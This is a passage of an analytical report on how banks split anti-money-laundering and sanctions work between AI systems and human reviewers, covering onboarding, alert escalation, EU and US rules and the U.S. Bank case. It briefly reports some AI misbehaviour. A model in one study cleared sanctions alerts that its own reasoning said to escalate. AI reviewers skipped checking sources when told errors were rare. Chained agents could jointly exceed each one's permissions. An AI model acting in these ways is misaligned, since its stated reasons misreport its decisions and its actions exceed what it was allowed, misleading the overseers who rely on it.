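If an hour of staff time costs $80, routing is the cheapest design when a miss costs less than about $9,300, recommendation is cheapest between that and about $15,200, and copilot is cheapest above that. If a miss costs $20,000, the figure used earlier to set a router's cut-off, the bank should choose the copilot, even though it takes five times as many hours as routing. If the 10,000 alerts arrive every month and each analyst works 140 hours a month, the bank would need 24 analysts instead of 5.

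### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

The ranking by missed reports is fragile. Changing any one of these inputs is enough to alter it:

- Copilot analysts miss 10% of reportable alerts. At 12% they miss as many as the recommendation design does, and above 14.5% the copilot is the worst design on both misses and hours.
- Reviewers catch 25% of wrong closures. If they caught more than 45%, recommendation would miss fewer reports than the copilot.
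- Reviewers wrongly close 5% of the alerts that the AI was right to escalate. Below about 2.8%, recommendation would again beat the copilot. At zero, routing would match it.

The ranking by hours can also change. If analysts could finish a copilot case in less than 11 minutes, the copilot would beat recommendation on both measures.

A weaker AI changes much more. Suppose it catches only 280 of the 400 and still proposes escalating 960 others. Recommendation then misses 104 reports and routing misses 134. Reviewing closures now takes about 39 hours per recovered report instead of 116, but the copilot prevents another 64 misses at about 24 hours each. Recommendation is therefore never the cheapest design. Routing is cheapest if a miss costs less than about $2,300, and the copilot is cheapest above that.

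All of this assumes that analysts using the copilot still miss only 40 alerts, which requires them to judge independently of the AI. If the AI misses alerts because it can't read branch notes, its summaries will leave out those notes as well. If analysts using the copilot catch only half of the 120 alerts that the AI would have missed, and 95% of the rest, they miss 74. If they catch only a quarter of the 120, they miss 104, the same as with recommendation, and take nearly twice as long. To find out how many they catch, a bank has to test analysts with the copilot on cases that the AI gets wrong, because testing the AI alone doesn't measure this.

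The comparison also leaves out needless escalations. If reviewers escalated 2% of the 8,640 alerts that the AI was right to close, somebody would have to investigate about 173 extra alerts.

### Combining the designs

A better way to compare the designs is by how much work each needs to catch the share of reportable alerts that the bank requires. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* uses such a measure, the share of alerts left for people at a fixed catch rate. In the example, the copilot catches 90% of reportable alerts in 3,333 hours, and a combination of all three designs might do the same in far fewer.

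Suppose the bank gives analysts the 600 riskiest of the AI's 8,680 proposed closures to review with a copilot, without showing them the AI's proposal. The system closes the other 8,080. Analysts still handle the 1,320 proposed escalations as recommendations. If those 600 cases include 20 of the 40 wrong closures and analysts catch 90% of the 20, they find 18. The bank then misses 40 reports in total and uses 860 hours, about a quarter of the time the copilot design takes on its own.

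That depends on whether the AI's scores help identify its mistakes. If they don't, the 600 will contain about three of the wrong closures, and most of the extra 200 hours will be wasted. The import firm's alert, for example, would stay among the closed cases, where reviewers could find it only through a random sample.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) simulates routers that send people the cases that score between two cut-offs. Lowering the lower cut-off found more of the positive cases, while moving the upper one made little difference, since the system already counts cases above it as positive. Extra review eventually brought very little benefit even though the simulated reviewers never made mistakes, and that point would come sooner with real reviewers.

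The combination also needs a way to escalate hard cases. A reviewer who can only accept or override has to guess when the evidence is unclear. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends recording unresolved cases that a reviewer escalates for a ruling, separately from errors caught, errors accepted and correct answers changed. In a bank, such a case could go to an investigator who has a copilot and more time.

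A later reviewer can reverse a needless escalation, but nobody later in this chain sees a case that was wrongly cleared. *meta-pipe* (2026), a paper on automating reviews of scientific studies, calculates that if each of ten stages is 95% accurate and errors are independent, only about 60% of the final results are right. The paper calls this estimate too pessimistic, partly because people correct some errors along the way.

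For a shorter chain, suppose a router passes on 95% of the 400 reportable alerts, first-line reviewers escalate 95% of those, and investigators report 90% of what they receive. About 325 of the 400 then become reports. If every stage misses the same difficult alerts, the true number will be higher, because the router will already have lost the cases that the investigators would have missed.

The router's wording also reaches later reviewers. If the router attaches "low risk, consistent with retail activity" to an alert, an investigator two stages later may read it as a colleague's finding. Each statement in the file should therefore identify the person or system that wrote it.

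| Link | Who answers for its errors |
|---|---|
| The router closes 8,080 alerts | The process owner |
| Reviewers check 1,320 proposed escalations | The reviewer for a careless decision; the process owner for the time allowed and the screen |
| Analysts judge 600 uncertain alerts with a copilot | The analyst for the judgement; the process owner for records the AI can't reach |
| Cases pass from one link to the next | One process owner for the whole chain |

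Firms often neglect the hand-over between stages. Three managers can each meet a 95% target while the chain as a whole loses far more than 5% of the reports, so one person needs to be responsible for the overall result. Chains of AI agents can have a similar problem. Hsu and colleagues warn that one agent may retrieve data, another build a transaction and a third submit it, together completing an action that none of them has permission to complete alone. The bank should therefore test and approve what the whole chain can do.

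The chain can also vary with the stakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests having people approve individual decisions that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable customers, and monitor the rest for exceptions, while managers review overall performance. That gives a bank a reason to send a high-value alert, or one involving a vulnerable customer, to a person even when its score is low.

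### When to change the design

Before automating more, the bank should have evidence about the exact cases it wants to automate. It can run the router for a few months while analysts continue to decide every alert without seeing the router's output. It can then investigate a sample of the alerts the router would have closed, including those the analysts also closed. More automation is reasonable if the estimated false clears stay within the limit the process owner has approved, and if reviewers were finding too few of the router's errors to justify their time.

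The bank also needs to be able to reverse its choice of design. If it adopts simple routing and keeps five analysts, switching off the router leaves them with 8,680 more alerts. At 20 minutes each, that is 2,893 hours, or about four months of the whole team's time, and new alerts keep arriving. The bank can rely on switching the router off only if it has enough staff time available to cover those hours. *When Not to Automate* asks how many hours of downtime an organisation could tolerate, which is a useful figure to have before the reviewers leave.

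Moving to less automation should be quicker and need fewer signatures. Hsu and colleagues list changes that would ordinarily end an agent's approval:

- a new use for the agent, or a new owner;
- permission to take more consequential actions;
- the removal of an important control;
- new ways for agents to delegate work to each other;
- a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the behaviour the bank tested.

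They also suggest that approval could lapse after a set number of days unless somebody renews it. This would suit routers, because a router that nobody has examined for a year produces the same tidy reports as one checked every month. A bank should add two triggers of its own for ending approval: a sample that finds more false clears than the process owner accepted, and a type of crime new to the AI.

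A recommendation design can also become a routing design without anyone approving the change. Hsu and colleagues would classify a system by how people use it. If approval logs show that reviewers consistently accept recommendations by reflex, they treat the AI as handling the whole task and involving a person only when its confidence is low, even if the software requires a person to approve every step. The bank then has to get reviewers to evaluate the recommendations again or adopt the controls that routing requires.

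An upgrade is a likely time for reviewers to start checking less. Lijo told AI models acting as reviewers how common errors were, and in 96% of reviews they looked up either all nine source figures or none. They switched from all to none at a stated error rate somewhere between 5% and 2%. People may relax more gradually, but this result is one more reason to retest human reviewers after an upgrade.

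### Is review worth keeping if it adds little accuracy?

Some people will object that this procedure treats review only as a way to catch errors. They think a person whose account or loan is at stake deserves to have a human consider the case, even if the outcome would be the same. The three versions of this argument, based on fairness, contestability and responsibility, support different conclusions.

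Fairness is a reason to have a person consider decisions that go against someone. It does little to justify the 1,157 hours of reviewing closures in the example, because the customers concerned get the outcome they would want. The people harmed by a wrong closure are the victims of the crime, and a review helps them only if it catches the error. Fairness is a much stronger reason to review loan refusals and account freezes. Even then, a reviewer who glances at the file and accepts the proposal hasn't given the person affected the consideration that fairness requires.

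Review may also do less than expected to make a process seem fair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the ability to contest a decision made people see the process as fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. A process can be fairer than people think, but *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the person subject to a decision needs room to understand and question it, however sound the reviewer's judgement.

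A bank can let people contest decisions without reviewing every case in advance. It can give reasons, explain how to object and have someone with the authority to change the decision review each objection. This would often be a better use of reviewers' time, although it helps only the people who object, and some people with good grounds won't. It can't work when the person isn't allowed to know about the decision. A customer can't contest a suspicious activity report that the bank must keep secret, so careful review beforehand has to catch some of the errors that an appeal would otherwise catch. This is a strong reason to have a person review such decisions even when the measured gain in accuracy is small.

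The argument from responsibility is that somebody should answer for each decision, and a process owner who accepted an expected 40 false clears has answered only for the total. This argument has some merit, because "we expected about 40 of these" is an honest but inadequate explanation to give someone who lost their savings. The bank can partly address this by assigning a person to investigate, explain and put right each error that comes to light. Collecting analysts' signatures doesn't help if the analysts had no real chance of reaching a different answer.

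Nominal review can also do harm, because other people rely on it. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes how a regulation that didn't cover systems with a human role gave firms an incentive to claim a human in the loop without explaining what that person did. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefit claims. The public register of algorithms stresses that the caseworker has the final say. A research participant pointed out that the register can't show the conditions caseworkers work under, which might include time pressure and having to explain to quality-assurance staff why they departed from Avola's advice.

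In the 10,000-alert example, an executive who hears that analysts review every closure will probably not guess that the analysts miss three out of four wrong closures. With routing, the bank misses ten more reports, but it is clear that no person examined the 8,680 closures, which makes it easier to argue for random checks.

A bank can also use the claim that its human review is nominal as an excuse to cut staff. Poor review can sometimes be fixed. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, lists what real review needs: evidence, information about uncertainty, links to sources, clear criteria and an institution willing to accept the consequences of an override. A bank that has supplied none of these can learn little from its reviewers' poor results. It should try review with all of them in place on a few hundred cases before concluding that people add nothing,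 especially for decisions the customer will never be able to challenge.

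## Apply the choice to customer onboarding

Onboarding consists of several tasks, which can use different designs. The bank checks who the applicant is and, if the applicant is a company, works out who owns or controls it. It compares the names with sanctions lists and lists of politically exposed persons (people who hold or recently held important public office, and those close to them). It then rates the customer's risk and accepts or refuses them. An analyst can correct a misread passport the same afternoon, but the bank may permanently lose an applicant it refuses by mistake.

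### What the law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), its new anti-money-laundering law, applies to banks from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) lets firms use automated processes, including AI, to make decisions about customers on three conditions:

- The systems process only data that the firm obtained through customer due diligence.
- Any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to increase or decrease the due diligence on them, involves "meaningful human intervention" to make sure that it is accurate and appropriate.
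- The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

The second condition covers acceptances as well as refusals, so an EU bank can't simply let a router accept applicants who pass every check. It also applies to a traditional scorecard, because the article covers automated processes in general. The article's heading refers to personal data, but the condition protects "a customer", so a bank would be unwise to assume it excludes companies.

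Article 76 doesn't define "meaningful", but a bank seems to have a weak case for compliance if a person steps in only when an applicant complains. The intervention is supposed to make the decision accurate, and the right to challenge the decision is a separate condition.

Nonnemann writes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that large institutions can no longer realistically review every customer or transaction by hand. The article doesn't require them to review every payment by an existing customer, but it does seem to require a person for each new customer. At 90 seconds each, 400 straightforward applications a day would take ten hours of staff time. Many banks could staff that, but they would still have to show that a 90-second review achieves something.

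The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published more detailed draft rules on 30 September. *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) specifies the information firms must collect. The European Commission still has to adopt it. Firms must onboard new customers under the new rules after July 2027 but can update existing files in order of risk, according to Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS*.

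US rules concentrate on what a bank must find out. Before opening an account for an individual, the bank must collect their name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows who they are. For a company, it generally has to identify everyone who owns 25% or more and one person who controls it. Neither duty requires a human to make the decision. FinCEN has proposed changes to its due diligence rules. In *The End of the Onboarding Snapshot*, a vendor's commentary, Díaz Santos (2026) interprets these changes as a move towards continuous checks.

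In the UK, the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 forbid a firm from taking on a customer if it can't complete due diligence, and the firm must then consider filing a report. UK and EU law both require senior management to approve a relationship with a politically exposed person, so a router can't complete these cases on its own.

### Wrong refusals and wrong acceptances

A bank that wrongly gives a criminal an account may still discover the mistake by monitoring the customer's payments. It rarely discovers a wrong refusal, because it has no account to monitor and usually never hears from the applicant again.

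The applicant may not learn the reason either. Under Article 69 of the European Union's Regulation, firms must report suspicions that arise because they couldn't complete due diligence, and Article 73 forbids them from telling the customer. An honest applicant with muddled ownership records could therefore get an explanation that omits the bank's suspicion.

When secrecy doesn't apply, a company that explains its decisions poorly can be fined. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025) describes a fine on a company that rejected people by algorithm, without human oversight, and didn't adequately explain the decisions when those people asked why.

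*The Agentic Oversight Framework*, a paper from Sardine, which sells onboarding agents, takes the opposite view of the costs. It describes a false approval as significantly more costly than a false decline, and Sardine trains its agents to be conservative. A false approval may well cost the bank more, but the bank's costs exclude most of what the applicant loses.

Suppose a bad customer causes $20,000 of harm, and later monitoring prevents 40% of it on average, leaving $12,000. Turning away an honest applicant costs the bank $300 in profit and costs the applicant $2,000 in late wages or lost contracts. If the bank counts only its $300 loss, it should refuse anyone with more than about a 2.4% chance of being bad. Among applicants at that cut-off, it turns away 40 honest ones for each bad one. If it counts the applicant's loss as well, the cut-off rises to about 16%, where it turns away about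 five honest applicants for each bad one.

Monitoring can't be relied on to catch a wrong acceptance in time, though. The criminal network on Cash App opened thousands of accounts before Block noticed, and a bank that accepts someone on a sanctions list may break the law on the first day. Where the law permits automatic acceptance, a bank should limit it to applicants with no unresolved checks, cap their payments for the first few weeks and have people review a random sample.

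Automatic refusal is much harder to defend, because the bank can nearly always ask the applicant another question first. But an applicant who gives up after waiting three weeks for someone to read a document has in effect received an automatic refusal, so the process owner should count abandoned applications alongside formal refusals.

A mistake at one bank can also affect an applicant at other banks. Sardine advertises that when one institution in its network identifies a new fraud pattern, the others benefit almost immediately. A mistaken pattern could presumably spread just as fast. Under Article 75 of the EU Regulation, a firm that receives information through a sharing partnership must assess it before using it to refuse anyone.

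### A design for each step

| Step | Design | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Routing: software passes clear matches and sends mismatches to a person | The process owner for the matching rules; an onboarding analyst for each mismatch |
| Ownership | Copilot | An onboarding analyst |
| Screening | Routing for obvious non-matches; recommendation plus review for the rest | The process owner for the closing rules; a screening analyst for each possible match |
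| Risk rating | Recommendation plus review | An onboarding analyst |
| Ordinary acceptance | Recommendation plus review in the EU; routing is possible elsewhere | An onboarding analyst, or the process owner if a router accepts |
| Refusal, or any high-risk case | Copilot | A compliance officer, plus a senior manager for a politically exposed person |

Software is well suited to the identity check because a computer can verify the digital signature on a credential, which a person can't do by eye, and because security professionals are poor at spotting fake IDs when fakes are rare. Liang (2026) reports in *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* that the EU's draft standards set common rules for documents, electronic identity credentials and other digital methods.

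Human reviewers are more useful when a customer's details don't match. Sardine mentions mismatches caused by names in a different order, different date formats and documents in non-Latin alphabets. A rule that refused every mismatch would affect immigrants most, so a mismatch should lead to a question instead of an automatic refusal.

To help establish who owns a customer, the AI can collect company records and draw the ownership chart, and ordinary code can multiply the shareholdings. An analyst should judge what the chart means. AMLA's *Article 12 Understanding the ownership and control structure of the customer* (2026), a February consultation draft, included in its test for a complex structure whether there are three or more layers between the customer and the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer). The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) objected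 that counting layers was a one-size-fits-all approach and asked for a qualitative assessment of the client's risk.

The banks have a point, since a chain may have four layers for ordinary tax reasons, or only one layer with a front man hiding the real owner. But the same draft also required firms to judge whether a structure makes ownership less transparent, according to RegTech Analyst's *Why AMLA’s Article 12 demands a new approach to corporate due diligence*. An AI's verdict that a structure "has a legitimate purpose" would be hard to check without redoing the work, so a copilot suits this step better than a recommendation.

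In screening, many matches share only a name with the applicant. One common name that Sardine uses in testing produces more than 60 hits for politically exposed persons and one for sanctions. The sanctions hit leads to an article reporting that the person is dead, so Sardine's agent can clear it. A reviewer can quickly check that proposal by opening the article and confirming that the dead man is the one on the list. News reports need more care because Article 76 requires firms that process data on criminal matters to distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions, so "linked to fraud" isn't an adequate summary.

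The risk rating often determines how much due diligence the customer gets. In the EU, changing that amount also requires human intervention. A recommendation design works reasonably well here because the analyst has just studied the owners and may know something the model didn't take into account. The analyst's form should include a field for the fact that most affected the rating, whether or not they changed the recommended rating.

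An analyst reviewing an ordinary acceptance in the EU needs a question that the earlier checks haven't answered, such as whether the planned use of the account makes sense for this applicant. The bank can test the review by planting test applications in which the planned use doesn't fit the applicant.

For refusals, the officer should see the evidence without a proposed outcome. The Greek teachers who reviewed wrong marks were less likely to correct harsh ones when they thought the marks came from an AI. If compliance officers behave similarly, showing them a proposed refusal would make them less likely to prevent the wrongful refusal of an honest applicant.

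### What the deployments show

Public accounts of AI in onboarding cover speed and document reading better than the quality of decisions. According to PYMNTS's *Incore Bank's AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks* (2026), Incore Bank tested AI agents on customer background checks with the technology companies Kyndryl and Google Cloud. The 99% figure is the system's accuracy in extracting data from onboarding documents. A compliance officer still makes the final judgement on risk. If the figure applies to individual fields and errors are independent, about a third of files with 40 fields would contain at least one error.

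PYMNTS also reports that 20% of financial firms use AI for these checks and 65% plan to adopt or expand it within a year. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises treating banks' claims of AI adoption skeptically, since they have no clear definition of it.

In Sardine's best-known result, one firm's average daily backlog fell from 14 hours to 41 minutes. Customers who had waited up to 20 days got an answer in about two minutes. The speed matters to honest applicants, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because software that accepted everyone would have cleared the queue at least as fast.

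To measure accuracy, Sardine had a compliance officer check the agent's recommendations. The officer agreed with 100% of its approvals and 90% of its refusals, and Sardine concluded that the agent had "onboarded no bad actors". The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, and if the officer had checked only 30 approvals, a true error rate of 10% would still be plausible. An agent that approved everyone would also score highly, because most applicants are honest.

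The officer was also checking the agent's work, so some of the agreement may reflect automation bias. Sardine treats this officer's verdict as correct, even though it puts human reviewers' precision below 95% elsewhere in the paper. A better test would be to review the same applications blind, then monitor the accepted customers for a year.

Sardine recommends starting with a "copilot" before letting agents decide some low-risk alerts. Its copilot proposes an outcome for a person to review, which makes it a recommendation design. At one client, the human part of some sanctions reviews fell from 5 to 20 minutes to about 30 seconds. An EU bank would need good test results to show that such a short review is meaningful. These agents can also use device and third-party data, which the bank would have to show it obtained as part of due diligence.

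Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025), in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, designed agents for the whole process from onboarding to reporting. They spent eight weeks with a Danish start-up applying for a licence to provide crypto services, and built, tried and revised the system in four rounds. Fixed rules scored the risk, and language models investigated alerts and wrote up cases. The agents could hand exceptions to a person, and the system logged each action and the reason for it.

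Axelsen and colleagues tested the system on 816,227 trades in gaming-related NFTs, a type of digital collectible, which produced about 3 million alerts. They evaluated the system's architecture, not its detection accuracy. Trade records contain no passports or company registers, so the test is weak evidence of how well the agents would judge applicants. Compliance staff found the draft reports useful, but no regulator had formally accepted the system.

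They estimate that the system could cut the work on a report by more than 98%, from an industry average of about two hours to less than two and a half minutes for the software and the reviewer together. Their advice to run fixed checks in ordinary code before using the language model is more useful for onboarding. They also expect compliance officers to become "curators of edge cases", so a bank would need to keep some ordinary applications in the officers' queue.

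### A company with three layers of owners

In an invented case from October 2027, a Dutch company that runs refrigerated warehouses applies to a bank in Rotterdam. A Luxembourg holding company owns all of the Dutch company. The founder owns 60% of the holding company, and a Cypriot company owns the other 40%. A Dubai company owns 60% of the Cypriot company, and one investor owns all of the Dubai company.

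Software verifies the electronic identities of the founder and one director under rules the process owner signed. A second director has entered her names in the wrong order, so an onboarding analyst compares the form with her passport and signs off the mismatch.

The copilot then draws the ownership chart and links each shareholding to the register. Code calculates the investor's share as 40% × 60% = 24%, just under the 25% at which EU law would count him as a beneficial owner by shareholding. But the page lists "Shareholders' agreement: not searched". The analyst asks for the agreement and finds that it lets the investor appoint three of the holding company's five directors. He therefore controls the company despite his 24% share, and the analyst signs a finding naming him and the founder as beneficial owners.

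The bank now screens the investor, whom it might otherwise have missed. Of 14 hits on his name, the router closes 11 because their birth dates are decades from his. The AI recommends dismissing two of the remaining three and treating the third, a man who was a deputy minister until the spring, as a true match. The screening analyst opens the sources for all three, agrees with the recommendations and signs.

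The AI proposes a medium risk rating. The onboarding analyst raises it to high, citing the investor's public office and a chain of companies that seems excessive for a warehouse business. The analyst signs the change, and the bank asks where the investor's money came from.

A compliance officer reads the file without seeing a proposed outcome. The investor's records show that he sold a shipping business before he took office, and the founder explains that several investors used the Cypriot company to pay for two new warehouses. The officer checks both explanations against bank statements, writes down the reasons for accepting the customer, and signs. The bank opens the account only after a senior manager signs the separate approval for a politically exposed person.

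If the company had refused to hand over the shareholders' agreement, the officer would probably have signed a refusal instead, because the bank couldn't establish who controlled the company. The officer would also have had to decide whether to file a report. In its letter to the company, the bank would give the reason for the refusal and explain how to challenge it, without mentioning any report. A different officer would hear any challenge, and the bank would keep the file for five years from the date of the refusal.

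## Apply the choice to escalating alerts

After a bank accepts a customer, it keeps checking the customer's name against sanctions lists and looking for unusual transactions. Both checks raise far more alerts than deserve attention, so a bank has good reason to let software close most of them. But wrongly closing a sanctions alert has different consequences from wrongly closing a transaction alert, so the two checks call for different designs.

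### The path of an alert

The FFIEC's manual covers referrals from staff, such as a teller who finds a deposit odd, and inquiries from law enforcement, as well as alerts from software. The FFIEC expects the bank to define the escalation process from first detection to the end of the investigation, and to name the person or department responsible for each step.

In first-line review, an analyst looks for an innocent explanation. For a sanctions alert, that mostly means comparing the customer's name and date of birth with the list entry, and for a transaction alert, comparing the activity with what the bank knows about the customer. An alert the analyst can't explain goes to second-line review, which may end in a report or, for a true sanctions match, a blocked account. Routing is attractive here because first-line analysts spend most of their day confirming that nothing is wrong.

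### Language models on sanctions alerts

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested whether language models could take over first-line review of sanctions alerts. Huyut works for a Turkish bank and chose open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers without sending customer data abroad. Huyut registered the hypotheses and tests in advance so that the results couldn't influence the choice of analysis.

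The watch list came from the UK and EU sanctions lists and had 7,103 entries. Huyut invented 12,200 customers. Of these, 1,200 were people on the list, with their names written as a Turkish bank might record them, for example with Abd al-Rahman as Abdurrahman, or with words swapped or mistyped. Half also had a slightly wrong date of birth, such as one with the day and month reversed. The other 11,000 were not on the list. Some shared a listed person's name but not the date of birth, some shared the date of birth and had a similar-looking surname, and the rest were ordinary customers.

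Screening software compared the names and raised alerts. For each alert, the model received the customer's record, the list entry and a 291-word policy. Under the policy, the model could clear an alert only if the customer's date of birth conflicted with every listed date or the name was really different. Small date discrepancies and spelling variants did not count, and the model had to escalate any alert it could not clear.

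Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared customers whose dates conflicted and escalated everyone else. These results leave out some faulty test cases:

| Method | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed persons wrongly cleared, out of 1,097 |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 17 |

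The models saved a lot of second-line work, but they let through roughly 2% of the listed persons.

All three models at first passed the registered safety test, which allowed them to miss at most 2 percentage points more listed persons than the rule, after allowing for chance. Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed 1.8% of listed persons, which should have been impossible because none was meant to have a conflicting date. A bug in the program that made small changes to dates could turn the 30th of a month into the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict. This affected 21 customers. The rule cleared them, as the policy requires, while the models escalated them against the policy and were scored as having caught listed persons. Without those customers, the models' extra misses could plausibly be as high as 2.5 to 3.2 points, so none of the models passed.

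The rule's perfect score should also be treated with caution, because it follows from how Huyut built the customers. A real customer may have given a false date of birth, or the list may have the wrong one. Still, the rule cleared 1,355 of the 1,653 innocent customers who raised an alert. The models' advantage came from the remaining 298, whom only a judgement about the name could clear.

The models also made different errors. DeepSeek mostly mistook small date discrepancies for conflicts, and Gemma mostly mistook variants of a name for different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen cleared the customer although its own assessment of the name and date called for escalation. A reviewer who read only the reasons would have found the analysis correct and could have missed the wrong decision. Ordinary code can catch this error by comparing the assessment with the decision.

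The larger loss occurred during screening, before any model reviewed an alert. The basic screening software raised no alert on the right entry for about 83 of the 1,200 listed persons, and it found only 69% of the Turkish spellings of Arabic names. A second search method increased that to 74%. A bank that tests only its reviewers, human or AI, would not detect these misses.

Huyut concludes that a model should not decide whether dates conflict, and that "its discounts, not its escalations, need human review" (a discount clears an alert). Huyut suggests letting code compare the dates and a model judge only the name, but didn't test that combination. The models tested were moderate-sized and ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger ones may do better.

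### Language models on money-laundering alerts

The model has no list entry to compare a transaction alert with, so it needs much more evidence. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, published in April 2026, mainly used a public dataset of 20,000 synthetic alerts and over 16 million transactions, modelled on the confidential records of the Danish bank Spar Nord. It also used a simulator that plants laundering patterns in artificial payments.

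The system first collects a bundle of evidence, including bank policy, customer details, the transactions and similar past cases. A language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. It must cite an item in the bundle for each factual claim and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. If a checking program finds an invented citation or an amount that doesn't match the records, the model tries again.

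The last check is to change a fact and run the case again. For the import firm, this might mean removing the pattern of deposits just under $10,000. If the model still recommends escalation and gives structuring as the reason, that reason can't have driven the recommendation.

In the results below, recall is the share of alerts warranting escalation that each method escalated, and precision is the share of its escalations that were warranted.

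| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Machine learning on alert features | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Machine learning on payment networks | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Full system | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Suppose 100 alerts deserve escalation. The rules escalate 78 of them, along with about 355 that don't deserve it. The full system escalates 75, along with about 67 that don't. It removes four-fifths of the needless escalations, but it misses 25 alerts where the rules miss 22. The paper ranks the full system first partly on its F1 score (0.62 against 0.29 for the rules), which gives precision and recall equal weight. A bank that worries more about false clears than about time spent on needless reviews would give recall more weight.

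The evidence checks made the written reasons much more reliable. In the full system, 98% of citations were valid, compared with 62% for the language model alone. The share of sentences whose details appeared in the cited source rose from 54% to 88%. When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the full system scored an average of 0.76 for responding properly, so its reasons still did not always depend on the evidence it cited. None of these checks can find a record that never entered the bundle, such as the teller's note. The study also had no human analysts, so it didn't test whether better citations would help them spot a wrong closure.

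The paper suggests saving computing costs by running the full process only on the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts. Confident closures would then get the least checking, even though a wrongly cleared alert would also look like a confident closure.

### How U.S. Bank set its thresholds

The U.S. Bank case is the best public record of what happens when nobody justifies a threshold on its merits, though it did not involve language models. The bank's parent company agreed to the account in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*.

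The bank's monitoring software scored transactions by how unusual they were. In 2004, on the vendor's advice, the bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of every alert above a given level of risk. That monthly number fell from 1,500 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. The bank also capped alerts from the six busiest of its 22 detection rules. In 2012, the bank had over $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators.

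Another setting blocked new alerts on an account under those rules for 90 days after the last one, however suspicious the new activity was. According to FinCEN, a 2013 review of just three rules found that the setting had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

The bank had good evidence that its limits were too tight. Staff regularly investigated small samples of activity just below them, and by October 2009, 17 of 47 such items (36%) had led to a suspicious activity report. The anti-money-laundering officer's memo gave the rate as 26%, apparently a miscalculation. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported average rates of 30% to 80% for the four rules tested. Members of the committee that set the limits wanted to loosen them but didn't have enough investigators.

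In April 2012, the bank stopped testing instead. According to the minutes, the reason was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the limit and get a review anyway. The analysis behind that claim used a small sample, and fewer than half of the customers in it crossed the limit.

A new anti-money-laundering officer then ordered an end to the fixed quota of 500. In February 2013, the bank replaced it with a score threshold, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. An examiner who asked only whether the bank used a risk score would have been reassured, but would have learned more by asking how the bank chose the threshold and what it found just below it.

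When the bank reanalysed six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 late reports on about $719 million. In February 2018, prosecutors charged the parent company with two felonies but deferred prosecution for two years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp For Violations* sets out a $528 million penalty, made up of a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million OCC fine. FinCEN assessed $185 million but required only $70 million beyond the $528 million, and the Federal Reserve (2018) added $15 million, bringing the total to $613 million.

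Investigators could not have prevented these misses, because the alerts never reached them. The vendor had suggested the original setting and a committee had adjusted it, but the minutes did not record why the bank capped its detection rules. The anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer in writing in December 2009 and asked to discuss staffing, then asked again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

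That officer looks like the process owner but didn't control the budget that determined the threshold. A bank should give its process owner the authority to refuse to sign a threshold that the staff can't support, and should make the executive who controls staffing accept written responsibility for the consequences. FinCEN's fine on the former chief operational risk officer suggests that regulators will hold executives at that level responsible anyway.

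The person who checks the threshold also has to be independent. At U.S. Bank, the employee who managed the software wrote its validation, asked a colleague to sign it, and assured the colleague that signing did not mean validating anything.

### A design for each kind of alert

One missed sanctions match can lead to a penalty. WilmerHale's *UK Financial Sanctions Compliance and Enforcement Update* (2026) describes a £160,000 fine on Bank of Scotland for processing 24 payments worth just over £77,000 for one sanctioned person in February 2023. The fine would have been £320,000 if the bank's parent company had not promptly reported the breach.

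The software failed there as Huyut's study would predict. *Penalty Publication Notice LBG 2026* (2026), from OFSI, the UK's sanctions enforcement office, found that the screening system could not match different spellings of the man's name. A separate check for politically exposed persons raised an alert the day before the breaches began. But as Greenberg Traurig's *UK's OFSI Imposes Penalty on Bank of Scotland for Russia Sanctions Violations* explains, the reviewer wrongly concluded that the man was no longer on the UK list, when he had come off only the EU list. OFSI also criticised the bank for not explicitly telling these reviewers to escalate any possible sanctions link to the sanctions team.

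US examiners treat a missed suspicious activity report more leniently than a missed sanctions match. The FFIEC manual states that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. If a bank followed a sound process and decided not to file, examiners should not criticise the decision unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. U.S. Bank's penalties were so large because it had a bad process and hid it. Victims of a crime lose as much whether or not the bank's process was sound. But a bank's legal risk in transaction monitoring comes mainly from where it sets the alert threshold, whereas every alert it clears in sanctions screening carries legal risk.

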